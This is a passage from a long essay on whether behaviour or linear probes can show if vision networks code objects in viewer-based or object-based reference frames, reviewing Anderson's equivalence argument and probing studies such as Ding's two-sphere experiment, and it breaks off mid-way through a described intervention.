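Zenon Pylyshyn favoured propositions, but rejected Anderson's conclusion in 1979. Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, restates the reply. Two theories are weakly equivalent if the systems they describe give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent only if the systems also produce those outputs in the same way. Suppose one theory calculates reaction times from an equation, while another says a response takes longer because it needs more operations. Pylyshyn says psychologists would prefer the second, even if both predict the same times, because they treat a reaction time as evidence of how much processing took place. He also points out that a claim about the mind can be true or false even if nobody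 yet knows how to test it.

The last point is right, and Anderson's result doesn't contradict it. A network has a particular format whether or not its responses reveal it. The point about reaction times is less decisive, because counting operations requires knowing what a single operation is and which operations happen at once. *Cognitive Architectures*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of memory scanning, in which people say whether an item was on a list they have just learned. Their reaction times rise in a straight line with the length of the list, but different processes can produce this pattern. People might check the items one by one, or all at once but more slowly when there are more.

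Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, challenged a different part of the argument, the assumption that an invertible function T relates the states of one theory to those of its rival, and argued that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively. This objection is strong for reference frames, because T connects two *complete* descriptions, while the theories psychologists actually propose usually leave something out. Tarr and Pinker's one-dimensional frame, for instance, doesn't record which parts share a side. No readout can restore a distinction that the code has lost, so a theory like this predicts particular failures, and an experiment can refute it.

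Anderson would agree that behaviour can rule out many models, since many make different predictions. An experiment that refutes one model also refutes every model equivalent to it. But any model that fits the results has equivalents in other formats that fit them too.

### What can break the tie

In the equivalence argument, the second system has no limits on its speed, accuracy or memory, and it never breaks. Real systems have limits, and these can make two systems with different formats behave differently. But an experimenter has to assume something about the mechanism to use a limit as evidence.

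Inferring format from processing time requires an assumption about when the system changes coordinates. An object-based system converts an object when it encodes it, whereas a viewer-based system can wait until it has to make a comparison. For example, an experimenter might show someone a turned mug, take it away, and ask two seconds later whether it was yesterday's mug. If the person converted the mug's coordinates at encoding, its angle should no longer affect how long they take to answer. But someone with a viewer-based memory could mentally turn the mug during the two seconds, and then the angle wouldn't affect the time either. Most image classifiers don't provide this evidence, because they do the same amount of computation for every image.

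Noise could also distinguish the formats. Suppose each stored coordinate of the dot is off by about 0.1, and the system has to point at the dot. If it stored the dot's position in the viewer's frame, it will miss by about the same distance whatever the mug's size. If it stored the position in the mug's frame, it has to multiply by the mug's size before pointing, so with a mug three times as large the error grows to about 0.3. Errors that grow with the object's size are evidence for object-based storage only if the noise in the code is constant, an assumption that Stevens's inference about surface tilt also needs. Turning the mug wouldn't distinguish the formats, because noise that is equal in all directions stays equal when rotated.

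Memory capacity can help distinguish object-based descriptions from stored views, because storing several views of each object takes more space. A system with room for 40 descriptions can remember 40 objects if it needs one object-based description for each, but only ten if it needs four views of each. Using capacity as evidence requires knowing how many views the system needs and how much room each takes. It is also hard to measure how much people are processing. Cooper and Podgorny found that people recognised polygons with 24 corners as quickly as polygons with six, which suggested that people match whole shapes at once, however complex they are. Anderson objected that the wrong alternatives for the complex polygons also had more corners out of place, so people could spot a difference after checking a smaller share of the corners.

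Anderson thought that efficiency could at least show that people use more than one format. The programming language INTERLISP had lists, which can hold any kind of information, but its designers added arrays and strings because lists were too slow for some jobs. By the same reasoning, a system that both reaches for objects and recognises them very quickly might have a viewer-based code and an object-based one. But Anderson doubted that efficiency could show what the formats are.

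Generalisation to untrained poses looks like the best of these tests for a network. The equivalence argument applies to two finished systems and doesn't imply that they would learn the same thing from new examples. Suppose a new readout is trained on each existing code, using only upright mugs, to tell whether the dot is on the mug's right. With the object-based code, it can learn the rule "the dot's first coordinate is above zero", which works in every pose. With the viewer-based code, the simplest rule that fits the examples is "the dot is to the right of the mug's centre", which fails when the mug is upside down. Success in new poses would favour the object-based code, if readouts learn the simplest rule in the code they receive. Failure would be less informative, because an object-based system can also have trouble finding an object's axes, as with Marr and Nishihara's horse seen head-on.

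### Losing half of a code

Neglect research relies on local damage to distinguish between internal formats that produce the same behaviour when intact. For example, two systems might store the positions of four dots on an object that is centred straight ahead of the viewer at (0, 0) and turned 90 degrees anticlockwise. One system stores the dots in the viewer's frame and the other in the object's. Undamaged, both can report all four. If the left half of each code is deleted, each system loses every dot whose first coordinate is negative in its own frame.

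| Dot | Position in the object's frame | Position in the viewer's frame | Damaged viewer-based code | Damaged object-based code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) | Lost | Lost |
| B | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) | Kept | Lost |
| C | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | Lost | Kept |
| D | (2, −1) | (1, 2) | Kept | Kept |

Dots B and C now distinguish the two systems, because the damage is not transformed along with the coordinates. No fixed lesion could make the object-based system fail on the same dots as the viewer-based one in every pose, since it would have to remove the object's top half in this pose, its left half when the object is upright, and its right half when it is upside down.

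This is why neglect seemed such good evidence, but the example makes two assumptions that may be false of a brain or a network. The first is that each code is laid out like a map, with neighbouring positions stored in neighbouring places. If the system instead spread every dot's position over all its units, removing half of them would blur all four dots. The second is that the damage only removes dots, and nothing later in the system reacts to the loss. Mozer's model is a counterexample, because competition and spreading activity in its damaged viewer-based grid produce object-based neglect of the barbell.

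All these tests depend on linking parts of a model to parts of a physical system. Buller argues in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* that cognitive scientists can't consistently claim that computational models explain human abilities while denying that each type of state in a model corresponds to a type of brain state. Without that correspondence, a brain's reaction time has no particular bearing on the number of steps in a model. Anderson likewise made an exception for decisive physiological data, but didn't expect to see any soon.

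### Similar scores from different codes

The equivalence argument shows that different codes can produce the same behaviour, but only experiments can show whether trained networks end up this way. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits. Both networks in a pair started with identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on the same images of all ten digits, in the same order.

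Mutlu counted a pair of networks as matched once both were at least 97 per cent accurate and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Of 20 pairs, 16 reached this point within 10,000 training updates. Mutlu compared the networks' activations using centred kernel alignment, which measures how closely the similarities between images in one network match those in the other. The difference score was 1 minus the average alignment at two layers, so 0 means perfect alignment. The matched pairs averaged 0.139 and ranged from 0.103 to 0.212.

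Longer training didn't remove the difference. In five pairs that trained together for 50,000 updates, the score averaged 0.190, although the accuracies differed by only 0.18 percentage points. The difference also doesn't depend on learning the digits in separate groups. In another five pairs, one network saw all ten digits upright and then turned by 90 degrees, while the other saw them turned first. All five pairs matched in accuracy, and their scores averaged 0.162.

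The matched pairs still gave different answers to about 3 per cent of the images. Since each network was wrong on only 1 or 2 per cent by the end of the main experiment, most of their mistakes must have been on different images. A finer behavioural test could therefore tell them apart, and the result mainly shows that equal *accuracy* is weak evidence of equal codes. Mutlu also didn't compare networks that learned the digits in the same order but from differently shuffled images, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the order of the tasks.

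A score of 0.139 also does not mean that the networks used different formats in the sense that matters for reference frames. Mutlu trained new linear classifiers on the frozen activations of each network after 10,000 updates. The classifiers for the two networks differed in accuracy by an average of 0.09 percentage points with 500 examples of each digit, and by 0.58 points with 50. Both networks had kept information about digit identity in an easily readable form, but when examples were scarce, it was slightly easier to learn from one network than from the other. This fits the idea that what a system can learn from a few examples reveals more than its final score.

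Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested the inference from behaviour back to the internal representation that produced it. Researchers often judge whether a network represents images as people do by fitting its activations to human judgements. Avitan and Golan used millions of trials in which people saw three photographs and chose the odd one out. For each of 20 vision networks, they fitted a matrix that reweighted and mixed the network's activations to predict these choices. After fitting, several networks predicted the choices about equally well, and none was significantly better than all the others.

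Avitan and Golan ran simulations to test whether their method could identify the network that had produced a set of choices. They had one fitted network generate choices as variable as people's, then fitted all 20 networks to those choices from scratch. If the method works, the network that generated the choices should predict them best.

| Simulated trials used for fitting | How often the true network came first |
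|---|---|
| Thousands | Below 20% |
| 100,000 | Below 50% |
| 4.2 million | Below 80% |

The method picked the wrong network in more than a fifth of simulations, even with 4.2 million trials. Guessing would be right only 5 per cent of the time, so the choices carry a good deal of information about the network that made them. But the errors were systematic. A version of OpenAI's CLIP often ranked first on choices that another network had generated. With ten more networks in the comparison, the success rate levelled off at about 70 per cent.

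The equivalence argument helps to explain these errors. The fitted matrix is a flexible readout, which can undo differences between codes. If the activations of two networks differed only by an invertible linear change, suitable matrices would make their predictions identical. The simulations are consistent with this explanation, because networks whose activations the fitting had changed most were harder to identify. When Avitan and Golan allowed less fitting, the true network became easier to identify, but all the networks predicted people's choices less well. They suggest testing with images for which the networks' predictions differ, or with images unlike those used for fitting. Human data add a further problem, because the true model, the human visual system, isn't among the candidates.

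### What successful behaviour is evidence for

Philosophers have asked the more basic question of whether behaviour can show that a system has a representation at all. The answer depends partly on what counts as a representation. Baker and colleagues distinguish three conceptions. The broadest counts any internal state that carries information, the second requires that the system could use that information, and the third requires that it does use it. An invertible change preserves all the information in a code, so on the broadest conception the viewer-based and object-based codes for the mug represent exactly the same things. The question of reference frames therefore arises only on the other two conceptions.

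Baker and colleagues give the example of someone wearing prism glasses that swap left and right. The person's visual system receives as much information as before, but at first the person reaches to the wrong side. In the equivalence argument, the glasses apply a transformation T that the readout doesn't yet undo. If the person later learns to reach correctly, either the code or the readout has changed, and the reaches alone don't show which.

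In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) proposes that an internal state represents a feature if (1) the state carries information about the feature, (2) the system can exploit that information, (3) doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and (4) the state helps cause that behaviour. Behaviour bears most directly on the third condition. Yetman requires robustness rather than success because a map that leads one person to the right place can reliably lead another, who holds it the wrong way round, to the wrong one. This is Anderson's point that a representation affects behaviour only through a process that uses it.

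The main alternative to representations that Yetman considers is a look-up table, a list that pairs each input with an output. In principle, a large enough table can reproduce any finite set of responses, so passing a fixed test never proves that a system has representations. But a table has no output for an input it doesn't list, so correct responses to new inputs are the strongest behavioural evidence. Yetman discusses two good examples.

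In one study, researchers trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, leaving out a quarter of the tree of possible games. When tested on games that included the missing part, it still made legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time. In another study, a language model was given 60 colour names paired with numerical codes and then had to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34 per cent of the time. The researchers then shifted all the pairings, which made every pair wrong but preserved the relations between the colours. The model scored 36 per cent, compared with 13 per cent when the pairings were random. It can hardly have memorised the shifted pairs, so it must have used the relations between the colours.

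Yetman says that such tests make look-up tables highly implausible in these cases, though success on them isn't necessarily diagnostic of representation. That seems right, and a similar experiment would give the best behavioural evidence about pose. Researchers could show a network thousands of new objects, each from one viewpoint, then test it on the same objects from many other viewpoints. The wrong options would have the same parts in a different arrangement. A network that only compared images with its stored views should do badly, and one that succeeded at every angle would almost certainly have some general way of compensating for pose. But it could do this either by turning each new view to match a stored one or by converting every view into the object's own coordinates before storing it, and both methods could give the same answer on every trial.

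## Decoding the reference frame from network activations

A system that rotates each new view to match a stored one can give the same answers as a system that converts every view into the object's own coordinates, but probes should easily decode different information from the two systems' activations.

### What an object-based code would look like

Several kinds of code could lead a network to answer "mug" whichever way the mug with the red dot on its handle is turned:

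| Code | What changes when the mug turns | Can a probe recover the mug's angle? | Can a probe recover where on the mug the dot is? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer-based positions of the parts | The positions | Yes | Only by changing coordinates |
| Object-based positions, plus the pose | Only the stored pose | Yes | Yes, directly |
| Object-based positions without the pose | Nothing | No | Yes, directly |
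| Only the label "mug" | Nothing | No | No |

The last two codes are equally invariant, so to tell them apart researchers have to decode where a part is on the object, in poses they didn't use to train the probe. A linear probe suits this best because it can do little of the change of coordinates itself. But success shows only that object-based positions are available in the probed layer, since a layer of basis functions, like Pouget and Sejnowski's, could make viewer-based positions just as easy to decode.

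Some networks have an object-based code because their designers gave them one. *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (Fischer, Sundermeyer and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to match each pixel of an object to a point on an imaginary cube. The cube is the same for every object and view, so the pixels showing a car's left headlight should map to the same place on it whichever way the car points. The network's output gives each visible part a position in the object's frame, and a standard geometric calculation recovers the pose from these matches. The 160,000 training videos had no labels for the objects' fronts or tops. Across five benchmarks, the median error in the recovered rotation averaged 25.5 degrees. Left and right shoes get the same frame, because the method doesn't represent handedness. On Tarr and Pinker's argument, this kind of object-based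 system would need something extra to tell an object from its mirror image.

Another design, *EquiCaps* (2025), uses groups of activations called capsules. Each capsule stores the probability that something is present and, separately, a matrix that represents its pose. Learned weights convert the poses of parts into predictions about the pose of the whole.

Ordinary image classifiers have no such built-in structure. Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, measured how a layer f responds when an image x undergoes a change T, such as a small rotation. They call the layer equivariant if

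f(T(x)) ≈ M f(x)

for some matrix M, and invariant if M is close to the identity, so that the activations barely change. In ResNet-18, a convolutional network they trained on small photographs, equivariance started at about 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1 and fell in later layers, while invariance rose from about 0.11 to 0.34. Training on rotated, shifted and rescaled pictures increased both. In the deeper layers, equivariance was about 0.62 with this training and 0.45 without it, so a network can become more tolerant of changes in pose while also keeping more information about pose. But neither score identifies a reference frame. Viewer-based positions are equivariant, and so are object-based positions stored with the pose.

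The viewer-based frame is easy to find in early layers. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) reports that linear probes at block 2 of four vision transformers recovered a patch's row in the image with an R² of about 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Removing the features that encode the row lowered R² to between 0.14 and 0.52.

If later layers convert positions from a viewer-based frame to another frame, positions may become harder to decode in the first frame and easier to decode in the second. *Probing neural representations of scene perception in a hippocampally dependent task* (2023) found this pattern in a network with layers named after parts of the hippocampus. An object's position on the screen was much harder to decode from the later layers, while its position in the surrounding environment could be decoded well only from those layers. However, this second frame is based on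 the environment rather than the object.

### Position relative to a shape or a row

Some units in image classifiers behave as if they record where a feature is on a shape. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, tested units in AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, much as a physiologist tests neurons. They showed the network 51 simple shapes at up to eight rotations each. A model predicted many units' responses well from how sharply part of the outline curves and the direction of that part from the shape's centre. The best example, in one of the last layers, responded most to shapes with a hollow near the top, and moving the shapes hardly changed which ones it responded to.

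This unit's frame moves with the shape but doesn't turn with it, because "top" means the top of the picture. At most, the network has subtracted the position of the shape's centre, and it may not have done that. A hollow that opens upwards is usually on the upper side of a shape, so a unit that detects such hollows anywhere in the picture would respond in much the same way without the network finding the centre.

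Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, separated the two possibilities for a row of three coloured squares. They placed the row further left in some pictures than in others, so that the rightmost square of the left-hand row was in the same place as the leftmost square of the right-hand row. They then trained linear probes on the models' vision encoders, which process the image before the language model receives it, to classify a square as the left, middle or right one. Guessing would give 33 per cent accuracy.

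| Encoder layer | Gemma 3, trained on both layouts | Gemma 3, trained on left layout, tested on right | Qwen2-VL, trained on both layouts | Qwen2-VL, trained on left layout, tested on right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.8% | 0% | 22.6% | 17% |
| 5 | 92.4% | 1% | 81.3% | 48% |
| 10 | 99.3% | 2% | 99.9% | 49% |
| 20 | 98.0% | 8% | 99.2% | 59% |

A probe that used only position in the picture could get every square right except in the shared place, where it would be right half the time, for an overall score of five-sixths, or 83 per cent. Position alone could therefore explain the 80.8 per cent at Gemma's layer 0. The scores of 99 per cent at layer 10 are well above that limit, so by then the activations must carry information about the other squares. But probes trained on one layout did badly on the other, so position in the picture is still a large part of the code.

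Cui and colleagues also swapped activations between pictures to test which kind of position affects the models' answers. Swapping the vision encoder's output made both the answer predicted by position in the picture and the answer predicted by order in the row substantially more likely. When they first removed the encoder's information about order, the language model built its own code, which was almost entirely about order.

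This is good evidence that a network can use two codes for position at once, as Tipper and Behrmann proposed for people. It isn't evidence of a fully object-based frame, because the squares are separate objects and "left" always means the left of the picture. The same problem applies to Arguin and Bub's rows of letters and circles.

### Mental rotation, layer by layer

A system needs more than an object's category to tell a rotated object from its mirror image. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2025) tested which layers of vision transformers contain enough information to do this. The paper compared a network trained on category labels with CLIP, which learns by matching pictures to captions, and with DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn without labels by giving matching outputs for different crops of the same picture. Each network came in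 three sizes.

There were seven tasks, each with 20,000 pairs of pictures. In half the pairs, the second picture showed the same thing from another angle, and in the other half it showed a mirrored version. The pictures showed block figures like Shepard and Metzler's, strings of letters or invented symbols, or fruit on a table. In the easier block task, the camera moved around the figure at a fixed height. In the "free" version, the camera's height could also change.

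For each layer, Mason and colleagues averaged the activations over all the patches of a picture, which gave one list of numbers, z, per picture. They then trained a small classifier to compute

p(same) = σ(h(|g(z₁) − g(z₂)|))

Here g is a small network that processes each picture's list in the same way and scales the result to a fixed length. The classifier takes the absolute difference between the two results at each entry, h combines these differences into one score, and σ turns the score into a probability.

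Middle layers usually did better than final ones. Every network did better than chance on the easier block task at some layer, but most had lost the information by the final layer. Only the largest DINOv3 could do the free version, and only around layer 18. The network trained on labels did worse than the others overall. A masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in missing patches of a picture, failed at every layer.

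Testing only a network's output can therefore miss information about pose that an earlier layer holds. The vision-language models that were barely better than guessing at telling rotated letters from mirrored ones may still have separated the two in their visual layers, since CLIP and DINOv3 kept the information about rotated text even in their final layers. *Emergent Region-Level Facial Correspondence in Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) describes a similar loss late in DINOv3, where regions of a face are more distinct at block 18 of 24 than at the last block.

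The classifiers also did worse as Mason and colleagues allowed larger differences in camera height. The paper compares this with how people's response times rise with angle. The parallel is loose, because the study varied the range of heights across tasks and measured accuracy, not time. But the result shows that difficulty can grow with rotation in a system that never rotates anything. A vision transformer passes each picture through a fixed series of layers once, and the classifier compares the results in one step. Khazoum and colleagues' model does rotate its internal grid, so the two systems work differently even though larger rotations are harder for both. Difficulty that rises with angle is therefore weak evidence of rotation over time.

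When Mason and colleagues turned a block figure through 360 degrees, the activations in a successful middle layer formed a smooth ring ordered by angle, while those in an early layer didn't. They reasonably interpret the ring as a sign of equivariance, but it doesn't identify the reference frame. The object looks the same after a full turn, so any code that changes smoothly with the view will trace a closed loop.

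The classifier's success doesn't reveal which reference frame the network uses either. The network could already describe objects in their own coordinates, or the classifier could learn to convert viewer-based features itself, since g isn't linear. Mason and colleagues also don't report excluding the test figures from the training pairs. If the same figures appeared in both, the classifier could have learned what those figures look like from many angles.

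They suggest that the masked autoencoder failed because learning to reconstruct pictures doesn't capture geometry. That seems too general. Khazoum and colleagues also got their rotatable grid by reconstruction, but their network had to encode one view, rotate the code and reconstruct a *different* view of the same object. The important factor may be whether the network has to predict a new view. Alternatively, the masked autoencoder may have held the information in a form that averaging over patches destroyed.

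### Units that respond alike to mirror images

Networks can become partly invariant to viewpoint without using an object's coordinates. In a part of the macaque brain that responds to faces, many neurons respond alike to left and right profiles but differently to a frontal view. *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* (Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in image classifiers and explains how it arises.

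They showed AlexNet 225 objects from nine angles each. For every layer, they measured how much the activations differed between each pair of views, then checked whether the pattern of differences stayed the same when they replaced only one view in each pair with its mirror image. This index is near 1 if a layer distinguishes views but not mirror images, and near 0 if it responds similarly to all views. For faces, chairs, aeroplanes, tools and animals, the index was below 0.1 in the convolutional layers and jumped above 0.6 in the first fully connected layer, where each unit takes input from the whole image.

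The explanation has two steps. Suppose f is the last convolutional layer, g is a left-right reflection, and h averages over all positions in the picture. If f is equivariant to reflection, then f(g(x)) = g(f(x)), and so

h(f(g(x))) = h(g(f(x))) = h(f(x))

The last equality holds because an average doesn't depend on where the values are. A detector for noses in profile might give (0, 0, 0.9) across three positions for a face looking right and (0.9, 0, 0) for one looking left. Both average 0.3. A frontal face might give (0, 0.1, 0), which averages about 0.03. The averaged unit therefore distinguishes profile faces from frontal ones, but not left profiles from right profiles.

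Convolution makes a layer roughly equivariant to shifts, but not to reflections, so the network has to learn the first step. Farzmahdi and colleagues showed what teaches it by training networks of the same design on different data:

| Training data | Mirror-image tuning for faces |
|---|---|
| Photographs of animals and vehicles | Considerable |
| Photographs of digits | Very low |
| Digits, half of them mirrored, with the same labels | Considerable |
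| The same digits, with mirrored ones labelled as new categories | Low |

The last two networks trained on the same pictures, so the difference must come from whether the task required them to ignore reflection. None of these was a face dataset, so the tuning doesn't depend on learning about faces in particular.

Farzmahdi and colleagues also kept only the parts of each picture that mattered most to these units and scattered them. The mirror-image tuning largely survived, so the units depend mainly on which local features are present rather than how they are arranged. Averaging discards the positions that an object-based description needs, but someone who measured only the units' invariance might mistake them for a step towards such a description.

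The same demand may explain why Mason and colleagues' label-trained network did badly. Its training included mirrored pictures with unchanged labels, which rewarded it for ignoring the difference the task tests. This can't be the whole explanation, because DINOv2 and DINOv3 also trained on mirrored pictures and did better. Farzmahdi and colleagues didn't find mirror-image tuning in the vision transformer they tested, so the averaging mechanism may not apply to vision transformers.

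### A probe that redraws the face

An earlier study makes the most direct claim that networks move from viewer-based to object-based coding. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Marr in Face*, attached what they call graphics probes to a transformer that processes pictures of faces. Instead of predicting a label, a graphics probe has to redraw the face:

1. The probe gathers information from the activations at one level of the network.
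2. Separate decoders turn it into a depth map, a map of surface colour, a camera view and the lighting. The camera view consists of six numbers for position and direction.
3. Where several probes cover the same pixel, the one with the highest depth value supplies the surface there.
4. A renderer, a program that draws pictures from three-dimensional descriptions, combines everything into an image.
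5. Training reduces the difference between this image and the original.

The probe can redraw a turned face from either a viewer-based or an object-based description. The viewer-based description uses a depth map of the face as it appears in the picture, with the camera pointing straight at it. The object-based description uses a depth map of a frontal face, with the camera moved to one side.

The depth maps were flat at the low level. At the middle level, they resembled a shallow relief carving, with surfaces that tilted but hardly rose. They were fully three-dimensional at the top level. The camera's left-right angle stayed near zero at the low and middle levels, but ranged from about −50 to 50 degrees at the top. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the network moves from viewer-based to object-based coding, in line with Marr's theory.

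They repeated the depth analysis with other architectures. The table gives the average variation in depth and in surface tilt, in thousandths:

| Network | Low: depth | Low: tilt | Middle: depth | Middle: tilt | High: depth | High: tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.210 | 2.71 | 2.59 | 29.8 | 15.4 | 59.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.262 | 2.93 | 1.12 | 26.4 | 18.4 | 63.7 |
| Vision transformer | 0.178 | 1.67 | 0.759 | 35.3 | 18.7 | 43.3 |
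| Swin transformer | 0.188 | 1.92 | 1.93 | 31.0 | 18.1 | 64.4 |
| Window transformer (main network) | 0.209 | 1.16 | 1.99 | 52.4 | 16.3 | 41.8 |

All five networks show the same progression from flat to relief to solid. But these figures describe shape, not camera angle, so they don't show that the other four networks also moved to an object-based frame.

As a control, Zhu and colleagues trained a network only on frontal faces. Even at the top level, its depth variation stayed below 0.015, their threshold for a three-dimensional shape. They conclude that a network needs varied views to build such a shape.

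The more serious problem is that Zhu and colleagues trained the network itself, from random starting weights, to reduce the error in the redrawn pictures. Its activations therefore developed to supply the renderer with depth, colour, lighting and a separate camera view. A probe normally reads a network already trained for something else and leaves it unchanged.

The training also rewarded an object-based answer more specifically. Besides the ordinary reconstruction, the renderer drew each face again with its depth and colour maps flipped from left to right, and training penalised differences between this picture and the original. Flipping a depth map that shows a face in profile makes the face look the other way, so the picture no longer matches. But if the depth map shows a frontal face and the camera accounts for the turn, flipping changes little, because faces are nearly symmetrical. The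 network could discount places where a face wasn't symmetrical, but the easiest way to satisfy the training was still to store a frontal face and put its direction into the camera view.

The renderer didn't guarantee this result at every level, since the camera stayed still at the low and middle levels. But in the main network, each low-level probe receives a window only a quarter as wide as the picture, and each middle-level probe receives one half as wide, which makes it hard to tell which way a face points. The change in camera angle could therefore reflect how much of the face each probe receives rather than a stage of processing. Window size probably doesn't explain the change in depth, because the ordinary vision transformer shows it too, even though its patches can exchange information across the whole picture from the start.

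The study is good evidence that a network can learn to separate a face's shape from its direction without labels for either when its training rewards doing so, but weak evidence that networks trained to recognise faces separate the two. To test that, researchers could freeze a face-recognition network and train only the graphics probe, without the flipped reconstruction, so that the drawing task couldn't change the network's activations.

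## Controls and interventions on decoded viewpoint

A probe can decode viewpoint for two reasons that reveal little about how the network works. It may rely on a simple property of the image, such as the object's apparent size, that could be measured without the network. Researchers need controls to rule this out. The probe may also rely on information that is in the activations but that the network never uses, and ruling this out requires interventions.

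*Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (2026) describes probes that recovered the angle of a rotated picture from the vision encoders of models that answer questions about orientation poorly. But each probe was trained on 80 per cent of a set of rotated pictures and tested on the rest of the same set, so it could do well by learning where one dark patch of a particular picture falls at each angle.

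Wang and colleagues used stricter controls when they probed vision-language models for how far a product had turned. They tested each probe on products it had not trained on, and also trained probes on randomly assigned angles. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, probes scored between 28 and 39 with the true angles and slightly below 0 with the random ones. This shows that the probes didn't succeed just by being flexible enough to fit any set of angles. They could still have relied on a simple image measurement, which would also work for new products and fail on random angles.

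Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, give an example of the second problem. They trained a vision transformer to count squares and rectangles. In the final layers, a linear probe on a single patch containing an object read the total correctly more than 90 per cent of the time, but replacing that patch's activations with those from a picture with a different total didn't change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly, yet moving one object's activations from a picture of two objects into a picture of one changed the answer from 1 to 2. The total probably reaches the final patches too late to affect the answer, which the network takes from a separate summary token.

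### Two spheres at fixed pixels

*Beyond the Training Cameras* (Ding, November 2026) is the most careful attempt to deal with both problems for viewpoint. Ding rendered 48 scenes with a red sphere and a blue sphere on a chequered floor. As the camera moved, the rendering program adjusted its zoom and aim to keep the spheres' centres at the same two pixels. A probe therefore couldn't decode the viewing direction from the spheres' positions in the image and had to use other cues, such as their apparent size, the shading, the shadows and the floor.

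The viewing direction, α, is the horizontal angle between the camera's line of sight and a line perpendicular to the one joining the two spheres. It is 0 when the camera faces the pair squarely and 90 degrees when the camera looks parallel to the line joining them. Ding took activations from a small square at the centre of each sphere and trained linear probes to predict α from one picture at a time. The eight networks were pretrained and frozen. Four were diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise in steps, starting from random noise. To probe these, Ding added noise to each rendered picture and recorded the activations as the network processed it.

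For comparison, Ding trained a small neural network whose only inputs were measurements of the spheres' outlines and shadows, such as their areas and positions.

Ding trained all the probes on cameras moving along six circles that passed through both spheres, then tested them on new scenes with cameras moving along four ellipses. Test cameras counted as "within" the training range if they were less than a quarter of the spheres' separation from the nearest training camera, and "outside" it if they were at least half the separation away. Random guessing would give an average error of 90 degrees.

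| Source of the prediction | What the network learned to do | Error within range | Error outside range | Fit of shared plane (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α | Generate pictures | 4.5° | 6.5° | 0.71 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Generate pictures | 6.5° | 22.3° | 0.87 |
| DiT-XL/2 | Generate pictures | 4.4° | 8.3° | 0.68 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Generate pictures | 2.1° | 7.7° | 0.52 |
| DINOv2 | Match crops of a picture | 2.6° | 6.8° | 0.69 |
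| Masked autoencoder | Fill in missing patches | 2.1° | 6.2° | 0.53 |
| CLIP | Match pictures to captions | 2.6° | 8.0° | 0.54 |
| SigLIP | Match pictures to captions | 3.0° | 7.5° | 0.41 |
| Measured outlines and shadows | – | 2.4° | 63.4° | – |

Within the training range, a decoder that used only measurements of outlines and shadows did as well as the probes on the networks. Tests in that range alone would therefore give no reason to think that the networks encoded anything more. Outside the range, the measurement decoder failed, while the probes on seven of the eight networks were still accurate to within about 8 degrees. The networks' processing also matters, because probes on their input layers had errors of 11 to 40 degrees even within the range.

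This is good evidence that the activations contain more than the measured quantities. But Ding didn't measure the perspective of the floor, which can influence the activations at the spheres, so a decoder with better measurements might also have worked outside the range. Every view outside the range also combined a viewing direction with a camera height that hadn't occurred near that direction in training. When Ding replaced the spheres with cylinders, whose tops become more visible as the camera rises, errors outside the range rose to 68 degrees for PixArt-α and 55 for DINOv2. The probes seem to have learned to rely on the visible tops, so they may have succeeded with spheres partly because spheres lack such misleading cues.

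### A shared plane

Ding also tested how the networks encode direction. Let h be the activations at one sphere minus those at the other, after subtracting their average along the camera's path. If direction has a simple form, then

h(α) ≈ w₁ cos α + w₂ sin α

where w₁ and w₂ are two fixed lists of numbers. At 0 degrees the activations are close to w₁, at 90 degrees to w₂, and at 180 degrees to −w₁. Together w₁ and w₂ define a plane in the space of activations, and as the direction goes through a full turn, its coordinates in that plane, (cos α, sin α), trace a circle.

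We should expect to find some such plane within a single scene, because almost any quantity that changes smoothly and returns to its starting value after a full turn contains a component of this form. Ding's test was harder because the same w₁ and w₂ had to work for every scene. The last column of the table gives the share of the variation in new scenes that w₁ and w₂ explained. In PixArt-α, they explained 71 per cent of the variation in the difference between the spheres' activations, but only 5 per cent for either sphere's activations alone. The share fell to zero when Ding shuffled the directions.

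A well-fitting plane didn't guarantee accurate decoding. Stable Diffusion 3 had the best-fitting plane and the largest decoding errors outside the training range, although Ding chose different layers for the two tests.

PixArt-α's plane hardly changed when Ding varied the lighting or the floor, and changed only partly with cylinders and cubes. But with scanned household objects in realistic lighting, none of the networks had a meaningful shared plane, and the best fit was 0.14. In PixArt-α, each pair of objects still had its own plane, which explained about a quarter of the variation in that scene. A probe trained on one such scene was accurate to 3 degrees for cameras within its training range, but wrong by 84 degrees for cameras outside it.

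Outside the range, probes trained across many scanned scenes had an average error of about 15 degrees for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 18 for the masked autoencoder, but about 100 for PixArt-α and Stable Diffusion 3. The finding of a shared plane therefore applies to simple shapes, and may reveal little about how these networks process photographs.

### Editing the plane in PixArt-α

To find out whether PixArt-α uses its plane, Ding edited the activations partway through the network:

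1. Run a picture from a test scene through the network as far as block 6, where the plane is clearest.
2. At each sphere, replace the two coordinates in the plane with their average over the training pictures. This removes the information about direction in the plane and leaves the rest of the activations alone.
3. Let the remaining blocks run, and decode α from each of them with decoders trained on unedited activations.
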